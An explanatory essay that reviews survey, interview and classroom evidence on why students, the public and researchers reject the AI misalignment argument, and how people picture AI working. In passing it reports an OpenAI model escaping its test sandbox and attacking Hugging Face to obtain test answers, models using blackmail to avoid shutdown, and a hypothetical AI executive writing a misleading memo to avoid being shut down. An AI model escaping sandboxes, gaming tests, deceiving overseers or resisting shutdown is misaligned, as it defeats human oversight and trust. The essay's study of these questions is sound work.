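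Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. People with the opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective believe that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who held the first perspective also tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average score of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

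Experts do not divide neatly into these two camps. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible. The computer science students who called AI a "tool" may not belong to Field's first group either, since they were mostly describing chatbots they already used.

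### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and many did not know the safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard of it but knew nothing more. Fifty-eight per cent knew as little about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than people.

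People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence that well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

More experts knew of instrumental convergence than Field's abstract suggests. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it.

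The link between knowledge and concern is also fairly weak. Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23. Familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

Even this may be largely due to the seven safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and are also very worried. Field gives no correlation for the other respondents alone, but their agreement with the statement about turning AI off can be roughly estimated. About 25 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven were among the 25, about four of the remaining 18 agreed, or 22 per cent. That is still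 well below 41 per cent, but it is based on only 18 people.

Even if familiarity and concern are linked, that would not show that familiarity causes concern, because concern could also lead people to become familiar with the subject. Someone who is already worried about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the idea silly will probably not look up "instrumental convergence".

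People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Forty-three per cent of Field's experts were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a textbook name for adjusting a model to reduce its average error on the training data, though most of them must have done this many times. Fifty-one per cent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least some had accepted something like step three of the argument without knowing its name.

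AI Impacts has data on the same question from a larger survey. It asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample's. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

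This is good evidence that AI researchers do not need to study the arguments before they take extinction seriously. It is weaker evidence that studying them makes no difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can hide a moderate change. Researchers who have thought about social impacts also may not know the case for misalignment. Familiarity with that case might change people's minds more about a particular mechanism, such as the off switch, than about the overall probability of disaster.

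An experiment could settle the direction of influence, and Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned short passages, then rated the nine statements again. One passage was a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a comparison and did not mention AGI or existential risk.

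Respondents liked Russell's passage best, and concern rose slightly after the readings, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled world views that are hard to shift. The result also seems to count against the idea that unfamiliarity keeps them sceptical, but the experiment was too small to support either conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and several hours of study might have had a larger one.

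Some sceptics criticised the reasoning in their written comments, and a better knowledge of safety terms would not have changed those criticisms. One respondent complained that a passage predicted the future by extending a line on a graph. Applied to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length that has any meaning in physics.

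## The reasons people give in interviews and classrooms

Surveys with ready-made statements show how many people accept an objection, but not which objections they would think of themselves. Interviews and class discussions are better for that, although they involve fewer people and depend on how someone summarises them. There are also few other sources. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position systematically, and it takes the arguments it examines from the popular media.

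### A politics class in 2026

The most detailed recent account comes from a pseudonymous instructor of global politics at an American public university. It covers classes in the spring and summer of 2026 and a day-long workshop on AI that the instructor moderated for a student organisation. Few of the students had programmed before, but those on the courses had read about AI and its risks, heard lectures on both, and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an agent that writes software on request. They all wrote down their views before class, and those who wanted to speak then joined the discussion.

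The students did not think AI had improved quickly. They had used chatbots since soon after ChatGPT came out, and the models of 2023 could already do most of what they wanted, apart from making images and video. They saw AI as a mature technology that would change about as much each year as the iPhone does. Claude Code did not change their minds, because people who have never built software don't know how hard it used to be. When the instructor had them try GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, they conceded that there had been some progress. The history of computer chess made them more doubtful, because machines had beaten the best human players before these students were born, and they wondered why so little had followed. Yet they often made fairly bold predictions when the instructor asked whether AI would manage a particular task by a particular year.

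The students agreed most clearly that AI does what people tell it to do and wants nothing. ChatGPT sits idle until someone types a prompt, and they thought the same was true of agents. They reasoned that a system with no desires could not want to stay switched on, so it would very likely stop when told to. The instructor also made the weaker claim that a system might act as if it had goals, and they rejected that for the same reason. If Claude Code deleted all of a user's files, they would blame user error and a defective product, not disobedience.

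The class also discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, uses up everything else, including people. The students replied that a system clever enough to extract the iron from human blood would understand that nobody had asked for this. The instructor suspects that many of them believe in objective standards of right and wrong, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and then follow. If so, their objection depends on a view about ethics as well as one about computers.

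Misuse seemed more plausible to these newcomers than misalignment. They agreed that someone could tell a very capable system to kill everyone, but expected a few governments and large companies to keep such systems under controls like those on nuclear weapons. They worried more about people relying on AI that was not capable enough, such as by letting Google's Gemini run a nuclear power plant.

Most students regarded talk of extinction as science fiction that distracts from job losses and environmental damage. They doubted that company leaders believed it, reasoning that nobody would build something they expected to kill everyone. Some suggested that talk of "rogue" AI helps companies escape blame for faulty products, as if Ford sold cars with bad brakes and complained about "rogue cars". The instructor then asked them to assume that the leaders were sincere. In several discussions, students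 concluded that this would be good news, because fear for their own lives might be the only thing that could make the leaders stop.

The students wanted AI companies to stop because they were very pessimistic about the economy. At least a plurality expected AI to have taken the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated, and many raised their hands when asked if they would personally starve as a result. They mainly supported a pause in deployment, to give workers time to adjust. Companies could keep training better models, which most safety campaigners want to halt. The students were willing to stop research too if nothing else would save jobs. In a poll they would count as supporters of a pause, but almost none of them wanted one because of misalignment.

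In the summer class, the instructor described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model, during a hacking test, escaped its closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the test's answers. None of the students had heard of it, and they were unimpressed. They thought OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had hacked. The instructor thinks they would have reacted differently if the model had broken out during a physics exam, and that the incident also seemed minor because it did no serious damage. The students were more interested in stories about models that use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The class did not spend long on the incident, and the instructor admits the explanation may have been poor, so the students' reaction is weak evidence of how newcomers would respond to a fuller account.

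### How typical the class was

Other people with experience of students commented on the account but confirmed only parts of it. One had taught undergraduates about AI at another state university. Those students were also pessimistic, mostly thought AI had no desires, and often expected the AI boom to collapse. But some found the arguments for existential risk convincing, and this instructor didn't remember many calling such arguments a distraction.

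A student who graduated in June 2026 reported almost the reverse. Classmates often called extinction talk a distraction, but the graduate had not heard the claim that AI has no desires and was surprised that anyone thought progress had been slow. The accounts may differ because the graduate's circle leaned towards computer science students who were already concerned about AI risk.

Not all computing students were concerned, however. When another undergraduate shared a long-range AI scenario on computer science chat servers, a critic replied that today's systems were "prediction machines" with no intelligence at all. The critic also dismissed the scenario's assumption of exponential growth as speculation and suspected that its promoters had something to sell.

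The original account describes one instructor's students at one university, and it mostly combines their views into a consensus, with few counts of how many people held each one. In a group discussion, a few confident speakers can make an opinion look more widely shared than it is. The instructor had also taught AI as a matter of national security and argued hard against the idea that progress was slow. Students accepted the distinction between narrow and general intelligence largely because they knew the instructor would be marking their work. The account therefore shows that intelligent newcomers raise these objections even after some teaching, but not how common each objection is.

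### What members of the public wrote in 2023

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows roughly how common different reasons are. The organisation recruited 1,101 Americans online and asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and why. Analysts then sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed, and one reply could fall under several headings.

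The most common reason, which 36 per cent gave, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. Another 23 per cent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Nine per cent said people would always control AI, and 5 per cent said it lacked the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm. Three per cent mentioned science fiction.

The first figure is partly due to the wording of the statement, which encourages people to argue about priorities. Respondents under 30, the median age, were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43 per cent against 28 per cent), which is consistent with the politics students' concerns.

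The objections that AI is under our control and that it isn't the kind of thing that could do harm are the closest to the students' main one, but at most 14 per cent of those who disagreed raised either. The others may still have doubted that AI could have goals of its own. They wrote brief comments on a sentence that did not mention goals, while the students had heard the argument and had to say where it went wrong. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards.

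The people who did mention control often had a clear idea of how it works. Several wrote that humans program AI, so it can only do what it is programmed to do. One argued that companies must already have complete control, since their products filter out illegal and sexual material. Another admitted not fully understanding AI but could not see why nobody would just shut off the computer.

Many of those who wrote "not yet" treated it as reason enough not to worry now, without saying why there would be time to act later. Other people leave similar gaps. *Why They Disagree* reconstructed the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast and found that 76 per cent of their conclusions about AI depended on at least one unstated premise.

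### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

Machine learning researchers who rejected the argument mostly gave other reasons. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting the case for concern and then asking what they thought of it. According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Many were early in their careers, including 38 doctoral students.

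Most of these specialists were new to the misalignment argument. Seventy-six per cent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for work on preventing misalignment. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates adds that most had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people or run out of money. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five researchers called the argument valid at some point in a long conversation, 40 never did, and two gave no answer. However, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Some of the 55 may therefore have ended the conversation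 unconvinced.

Those who rejected the argument gave several common reasons. Some thought that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem. Others expected developers to test their systems and add safeguards before release, or to design an objective that avoided the problem. Some said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and thought AI might therefore be no more dangerous than humans.

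Gates next asked about instrumental goals. He supposed that the AI chief executive notices its plans failing because people keep shutting it down. If it needs their approval, it might send them a one-page memo that leaves out whatever would make them object. Again, 55 researchers at some point accepted the argument that such incentives would arise and be dangerous, while 36 did not and six gave no answer. Those who objected mostly said that nobody would design an objective with this effect, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. When they discussed the two arguments further, 17 researchers said that misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

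Researchers' views of the future mattered more than their familiarity with the subject. Seventy-five per cent said at some point that AGI, loosely defined as systems able to do every current human job, would eventually exist. Twenty-two per cent thought it never would, usually because they could not see current methods leading there. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) concludes that expecting AGI is almost a prerequisite for worrying about it. The politics students' belief in slow progress probably has a similar effect, since the argument is about systems far more capable than the chatbots they know. The researchers' forecasts are now dated, and many of the researchers might answer differently today.

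Having heard of alignment made only a small difference to whether people accepted the first argument. Thirty of the 55 who called it valid had never heard of alignment. The published figures imply that slightly more than half of those new to alignment accepted the argument at some point, compared with a little over 60 per cent of the others. Field later found a similarly weak link between knowing safety terms and being worried.

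The researchers' specialities may have mattered more. About 30 per cent of the reinforcement learning specialists rejected the first argument, compared with almost 60 per cent of those who worked on language or computer vision. But each group had 11 to 19 people, and Gates calls the comparisons between fields chaotic and mistrusts most of them. If the difference is real, it may be because people who train agents with rewards have seen how easily rewards go wrong.

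All these counts depend on rough coding. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, labelled most of the transcripts without blinding, and nobody checked every label. The category for problems that normal development would solve included very different replies. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, although nearly everyone answered the two questions about the arguments.

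Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) that it had led them to do something new in their work. This is a striking result for a single conversation, but it doesn't show that half of them came to accept the argument, because the question did not cover how their beliefs had changed. Of the 47 who had called the first argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, so about 60 per cent of the other 35 must have done so. Some of these sceptics may have moved towards the argument, while others may have found better reasons to reject it.

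### Where students and researchers part ways

The politics students and Gates's researchers objected to different steps of the misalignment argument. The students denied that AI has goals. The researchers were more willing to grant that a badly chosen objective could cause trouble, but they expected developers to choose a better one, or to notice the problem and fix it in time. Explaining how training can produce goal-directed behaviour might answer the students' objection, but it would tell the researchers little they didn't already know.

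Some of this contrast may come from how the conversations began. Gates's example gave the AI chief executive an objective from the start, so the researchers did not have to decide whether an AI could have one. The students had a chatbot in mind. But more than a third of Field's AI experts shared the students' view, so the objection is not limited to beginners.

Students are not the only people who call extinction talk a distraction. In a discussion published by AIhub, Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, agreed that such talk diverts attention from more immediate threats.

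The researchers' confidence in engineering also has prominent defenders. *Why They Disagree* compares the reasoning of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that developers can manage catastrophic risks because AI will improve gradually and countermeasures will appear along the way. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligent system safe forever would be like writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The two agree about what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

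| Objection | Who raises it |
|---|---|
| AI is improving slowly, or will never reach human level | Politics students; about a fifth of the researchers |
| It isn't a threat yet | 22% of the disagreeing public |
| AI only does what people tell it and wants nothing | Politics students; some of the disagreeing public; some of Field's experts |
| A capable system would understand what we meant | Politics students |
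| It would stop when told, or we could switch it off | Politics students; a few of the disagreeing public; some of Field's experts |
| Developers will give it a harmless objective | Researchers; a few of the disagreeing public |
| Testing, oversight or ordinary engineering will deal with the problem | Researchers; LeCun |
| Alignment need not be perfect, and people are misaligned too | Researchers |
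| Misuse or some other problem matters more | Politics students; 36% of the disagreeing public put other problems first; some researchers |
| Extinction talk is a distraction or serves the companies | Politics students; Dietterich, on the first point |

### Objections that the interviews missed

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also lists 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list is broad enough to be useful for finding gaps in this catalogue. Yampolskiy is not neutral, however. He likens rejecting AI risk to denying climate change, and he dismisses most of the objections in a few sentences. A later survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which presupposes that they are mistakes. Neither work can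 settle which objections are sound.

Most of what the students and researchers said has a counterpart in the list, including the students' worry about incompetent AI. The list also contains several objections that hardly came up in the classroom or the interviews. One is that an AI without a body could not hurt anyone, which only two of Rethink Priorities' 342 respondents mentioned. Others are that government regulation will prevent any disaster, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of superintelligent systems before they exist. A few people accept that AI may replace humanity and don't mind, because they think more advanced beings would deserve to win. That disagreement is about values, so evidence about how AI systems behave would not resolve it.

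The reply "just add a constraint" does not appear in that form among the common reasons from the classroom or Gates's interviews, and this is the most important gap. Yampolskiy quotes Stuart Russell, who says that technical audiences deny AI risk, accept it but argue against working on it, or propose an instant solution that begins "can't we just". Yampolskiy's own examples include putting the AI in a box and giving it laws to follow, and the second of these is a way of adding a constraint. The researchers came close to this reply when they said that developers would design a harmless objective, as did the member of the public who thought AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". LeCun has made a similar point about a robot so determined to fetch coffee that it destroys everything in its path. In his view, engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a machine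 and extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards.

The 2021 list is also incomplete, since it omits the researchers' claim that alignment need not be perfect and the students' suspicion that companies talk about rogue AI to avoid liability for their products.

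## How beginners think computers and AI work

Some of these objections may come from how people picture a computer. If programmers had written out all of ChatGPT's behaviour in advance, suggesting one more rule would be a sensible reply to the misalignment argument. Pollsters and education researchers have recorded several such mental models, but they have rarely asked the same people about the argument, so the links between particular models and particular objections are mostly inferences.

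### Databases and scripts

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of their published data, reports that 45 per cent thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 per cent thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background was writing each answer. Only 28 per cent chose the correct description, that it was guessing which words should come next based on patterns it had learned.

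With four options, random guessing would have produced a similar share of correct answers. But far more people would have chosen the human in the background, so most people probably had some picture in mind. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27 per cent choosing the correct description and 44 per cent choosing the database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that AI systems make things up (49 against 52 per cent).

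The survey also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine per cent correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 per cent thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23 per cent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did better on this question, and older people were more likely to choose the rules. Some users may therefore know that a chatbot learned from text but imagine that it keeps the text and searches through it.

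The database picture is partly right, because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The survey's correct answer is incomplete, because it covers pre-training but not the rewards used in post-training, which much of the misalignment argument is about. A person could choose that answer and still not know what matters most for the argument.

Some students still think AI looks up code in a database after completing a first programming course. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) studied 120 students at three selective American institutions who had completed such a course. The students described small programs in English, and an AI system nicknamed Charlie turned the descriptions into code. When interviewers asked how they imagined Charlie worked, 46 students said it relied on keywords, and 16 of them thought it used the keywords to find matching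 code in a database or dictionary. Only 19 compared it to ChatGPT or a similar model, although 73 per cent of the students had heard of at least one.

Beginners learn about dictionaries, which store a value under each keyword, in their first programming course. Some of these students seem to have assumed that Charlie, an unfamiliar system, worked like a dictionary because that was the nearest thing they had studied. A dictionary returns the same value each time it is given the same keyword, so their explanation could not account for one of Charlie's more frustrating behaviors, writing different programs when given the same description twice.

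More advanced students know more, but some still think of a language model as a database. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students on why language models "hallucinate", or state false things fluently. Some replied that a model invents an answer when it cannot find one in its data, and one blamed errors in the code. But of the comments that blamed the way models generate text, over 40 per cent mentioned statistical prediction of the next word. The students answered online and could have looked this up, so the survey may overstate what they knew.

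A few of the students' explanations came close to the first step of the misalignment argument, that a system can pursue a stand-in for what its users want. One student thought ChatGPT answered "just for the sake of giving me an answer", and another said its purpose was always to answer, right or wrong. They were explaining its mistakes, however, and nobody asked whether the same behavior might be dangerous in a more capable system.

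Teaching can correct some of these ideas. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce false or strange text, both before and after a lesson. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. Students also talked more about training data, though their understanding was still incomplete.

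### A hidden mind in the machine

In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) identified three kinds of error that novices from primary school to college age made regardless of programming language. Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the assumption that there is "a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language" that can interpret what the programmer means.

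One kind of error, parallelism, is the belief that different lines of a program can be active at the same time. Sugar Labs' *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, a mailing-list discussion, gives the example of a program that checks whether a number called Size equals 10 and, if so, prints "Hello". Later lines change Size. The computer makes the check only once, before it reaches those lines, but a beginner may expect "Hello" to appear as soon as Size reaches 10, as if the check were still running.

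The other two are intentionality, in which beginners credit the program with foresight, and egocentrism, in which they assume the code contains more of their meaning than they wrote down. Someone who makes the egocentrism error leaves out an instruction because it seems too obvious to state. A person might similarly expect a future AI system to fill in every unstated condition, such as not harming anyone.

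Later tests of the superbug are scarce. In *Conceptual Understandings of Novice Programmers*, Gesthuizen and Chandler (2014) remarked that similar studies were hard to find and ran one with 29 Australian students aged 15 to 17. They showed the students two lines of code, one of which stored the word "Cat", and asked them to draw what this looked like inside the computer. Several students drew cats, and Gesthuizen and Chandler saw possible traces of Pea's three errors in the drawings. The study was at best an indirect test, because the students did not have to write a program or predict what one would do.

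Research on AI has found a similar tendency to imagine a mind. In *Myths, Mis- and Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that learners tend to attribute human-like characteristics to AI and often have limited technical understanding. Learners' views of its dangers and benefits were often vague and all-or-nothing.

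One of the larger studies of children comes from Finland. Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the written answers of 195 children aged 12 and 13 and found three types of misconception:

- Thirty-five children (18 per cent) described AI as human-like, with thoughts, emotions or a personality. Some called it a "lifeform" or a "species".
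- Twelve (6 per cent) thought of it as a machine with knowledge or intelligence installed in advance, which resembles the adults' database.
- Ten (5 per cent) did not think it was a technology at all. They took "artificial intelligence" to mean something people do, such as thinking before acting or pretending to know things.

The Finnish language may have contributed to the last two misconceptions. The first part of the Finnish word for AI can also mean "act", and the word for computer translates literally as "knowledge machine". The children answered in spring 2021, before ChatGPT, and most showed none of the three misconceptions. Only 18 per cent rated their knowledge of AI as good, so Mertala and Fagerlund think these ideas are superficial and fairly easy to correct.

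Learning to program may make people less likely to think a computer has a hidden mind and more likely to think it follows a script. Beginners discover, usually after many failed programs, that the computer runs the code they wrote even when they meant something else. None of the 120 students who worked with Charlie described it as sentient. But people who apply the same lesson to a language model may conclude that it, too, can only follow instructions someone wrote.

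Language models also make the superbug less of a mistake than it used to be, since they can work out much of what a person means. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), beginners spent half an hour programming with Copilot, an AI system that suggests code. One said that it "like read my mind", and another wondered whether it knew what they were trying to do. Copilot often supplies an instruction that a beginner has left out, which a traditional programming language would not do.

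Comments like these do not prove that people think the machine has a mind. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lacked the vocabulary to describe how chatbots work, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". Engineers also say that a program "wants" a number, though they know it has no desires.

### From the picture to the objection

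The script picture leads most directly to an objection. If a chatbot follows prewritten instructions, bad behaviour must come from a missing or faulty instruction, which a programmer can add or correct. The Rethink Priorities respondents who wrote that AI can only do what it is programmed to do reasoned this way. Their replies are some of the best evidence that the picture and the objection are linked, because they contain both. But some people may already have been confident about AI and used the picture to justify their confidence.

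Someone who pictures AI as a database should find the idea of AI goals absurd. A database returns whatever matches the request and has no goals such as getting money or staying switched on. This person would attribute false answers to gaps in the records and expect more complete data to fix them. This view would explain why the politics students insisted that AI wants nothing, but the instructor's account doesn't record how they thought a chatbot produced its answers.

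The belief that an AI has a human-like mind could support the reply that a capable AI would know what we meant. We rely on other people to understand instructions sensibly, and a colleague asked to make paperclips would not turn the customers into paperclips. But people also know that minds can be hostile. One Finnish child wrote that AI would one day destroy the world. In a small interview study, *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people talk to ChatGPT until it produced nonsense. Those with a background in computer science or long experience of language models took the nonsense for an error, while novices thought the system was acting on its own. To some participants, ChatGPT came to seem like an alien, or like a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity.

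A larger survey also suggests that belief in an AI mind is associated more with fear than with reassurance. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults about AI systems that can feel and perceive the world from their own point of view. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences, and 14 per cent disagreed. Respondents were divided on whether such systems would behave more morally. The systems were hypothetical, and most respondents thought it unlikely that AI had experiences yet.

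Someone who has correctly learned that a language model predicts the next word may object that it does nothing else and therefore cannot pursue a goal. The critic who called today's systems "prediction machines" gave a broadly accurate description of pre-training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that slogans such as "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for more limited or more complicated arguments. When people repeat the slogans without those arguments, a partial explanation can sound complete.

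People may also switch between views of AI. The politics students thought that AI only does what it is told, yet they expected a superintelligent paperclip maker to understand what nobody had stated. These beliefs are compatible if the first is about ChatGPT and the second is about a far more advanced machine, but they make it harder to predict a person's objection from a single survey question about chatbots.

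Misconceptions about AI do not stop people from worrying about it. In the Searchlight survey, 72 per cent chose a wrong description of how AI answers questions, and a year later 73 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. If both figures held for the same population at the same time, at least 45 per cent of Americans would both misunderstand how AI answers questions and fear what it might become. Much of that fear is about people misusing AI, a danger that hardly depends on whether the system is a database, a script or a mind.

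### An experiment on human-like language

If a human-like picture of AI affects people's views on losing control of it, articles that describe AI in human terms might too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 American adults recruited online between January and May 2026. Participants answered the same questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The main texts took a neutral stance and covered either language models or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix.

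Each text had two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The questions included statements about loss of control, such as the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This method can provide evidence that something makes no difference, rather than just failing to detect a difference. When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on views about loss of control. The result was inconclusive for the language-model texts alone, which are more relevant because few people expect Netflix's recommendation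 system to escape human control.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change some views. But the result for loss of control was inconclusive even in this group. The questions about control may therefore not be able to detect a change after one session, which makes the lack of an effect from human-like language less informative.

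The wording also probably didn't change anyone's mental model. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers counted the human-like expressions in their descriptions. Among readers of the language-model texts, there was strong evidence that which version they read did not affect this count. If the readers' picture of AI stayed the same, we can't learn from the experiment how changing it would affect their views on control.

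### A study that would test the links

In a direct test, researchers would ask people who know little about AI to explain in their own words what a chatbot does when it answers a question. The participants would then choose among descriptions like Searchlight's, because everyday language is a poor guide to what people believe. Next, they would read the four-step argument and write down their objections, which someone who had not seen their earlier answers would sort. If the proposed links are real, people who picture a script should be the most likely to suggest adding a rule, and people who picture a database should be the most likely to say that AI has no goals.

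This would not show whether people's picture of AI causes their objection, since age or education could influence both. To find out, researchers would have to change some participants' picture of AI before they read the argument. They could randomly assign half to a lesson on how developers train language models and the other half to an equally long lesson on an unrelated subject.

Existing experiments have used parts of this design. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared different ways of introducing language models. It explained the mechanism to one group, then checked whether they understood that models generate text by repeated prediction and not by copying, using search engines or following strict rules. MIT Media Lab's *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it* describes an experiment in which the description people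 were given of an AI agent changed both their mental model of it and how they behaved towards it. The remaining step is to present the misalignment argument afterwards and record the objections.

Rethink Priorities found that some objections are uncommon, so the study would need a large sample. It would also need to examine each objection separately. Learning that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line should make people less likely to propose another rule, but it shouldn't change whether they think climate change is more urgent. If both replies became less common, the lesson might just have made people defer more to the researchers. If people stopped believing that programmers script a model's behaviour but kept proposing rules, that belief was probably not the source of the objection.

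## Experiments that try to persuade people

In the persuasion experiments run so far, researchers usually ask people how likely an AI disaster is, show them a case for worrying about it, and then ask again. These experiments test something simpler than whether someone's picture of AI leads to a particular objection. In the studies that report an average, the estimate rose by one to seven percentage points. These figures are hard to interpret because people also change their answers for reasons other than the argument, and most of the studies had no comparison group to show how often that happens.

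### Ten arguments and a decoy

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for existential risk on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

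In the main poll, 65 per cent gave the same answer both times, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate started at 24 per cent and rose by about 1.3 points. These shares imply that roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that wide would occur in about one poll in 15.

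The answer format mattered a lot by comparison. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. The buttons offered ranges, including "under 1 per cent", and people who used them gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything.

The main poll also included a decoy. Like the other texts, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Some may have meant that it made a good case for AI making music, since participants were not asked what the argument was supposed to prove. But the decoy also ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates of disaster, so two of the real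 arguments did worse.

How compelling people rate an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

About 45 people read each argument, so the ranking of the ten is uncertain. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of control: powerful people choosing a future that others would find terrible, AI helping people develop dangerous technologies, and change becoming too fast for anyone to direct. The argument about AI as a second species ranked lower, as did the one about competent agents with harmful goals, which is closest to the misalignment argument. This fits polls such as Quinnipiac's, which found that more Americans feared people using AI than AI acting by itself.

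The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, perhaps because of its wording rather than because the public ignores experts. In the version on AI Impacts' list, typical experts put the risk at between 0.4 and 5 per cent, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent. Someone who trusted the experts completely would have lowered their estimate, which would have counted as a failure to persuade in the poll.

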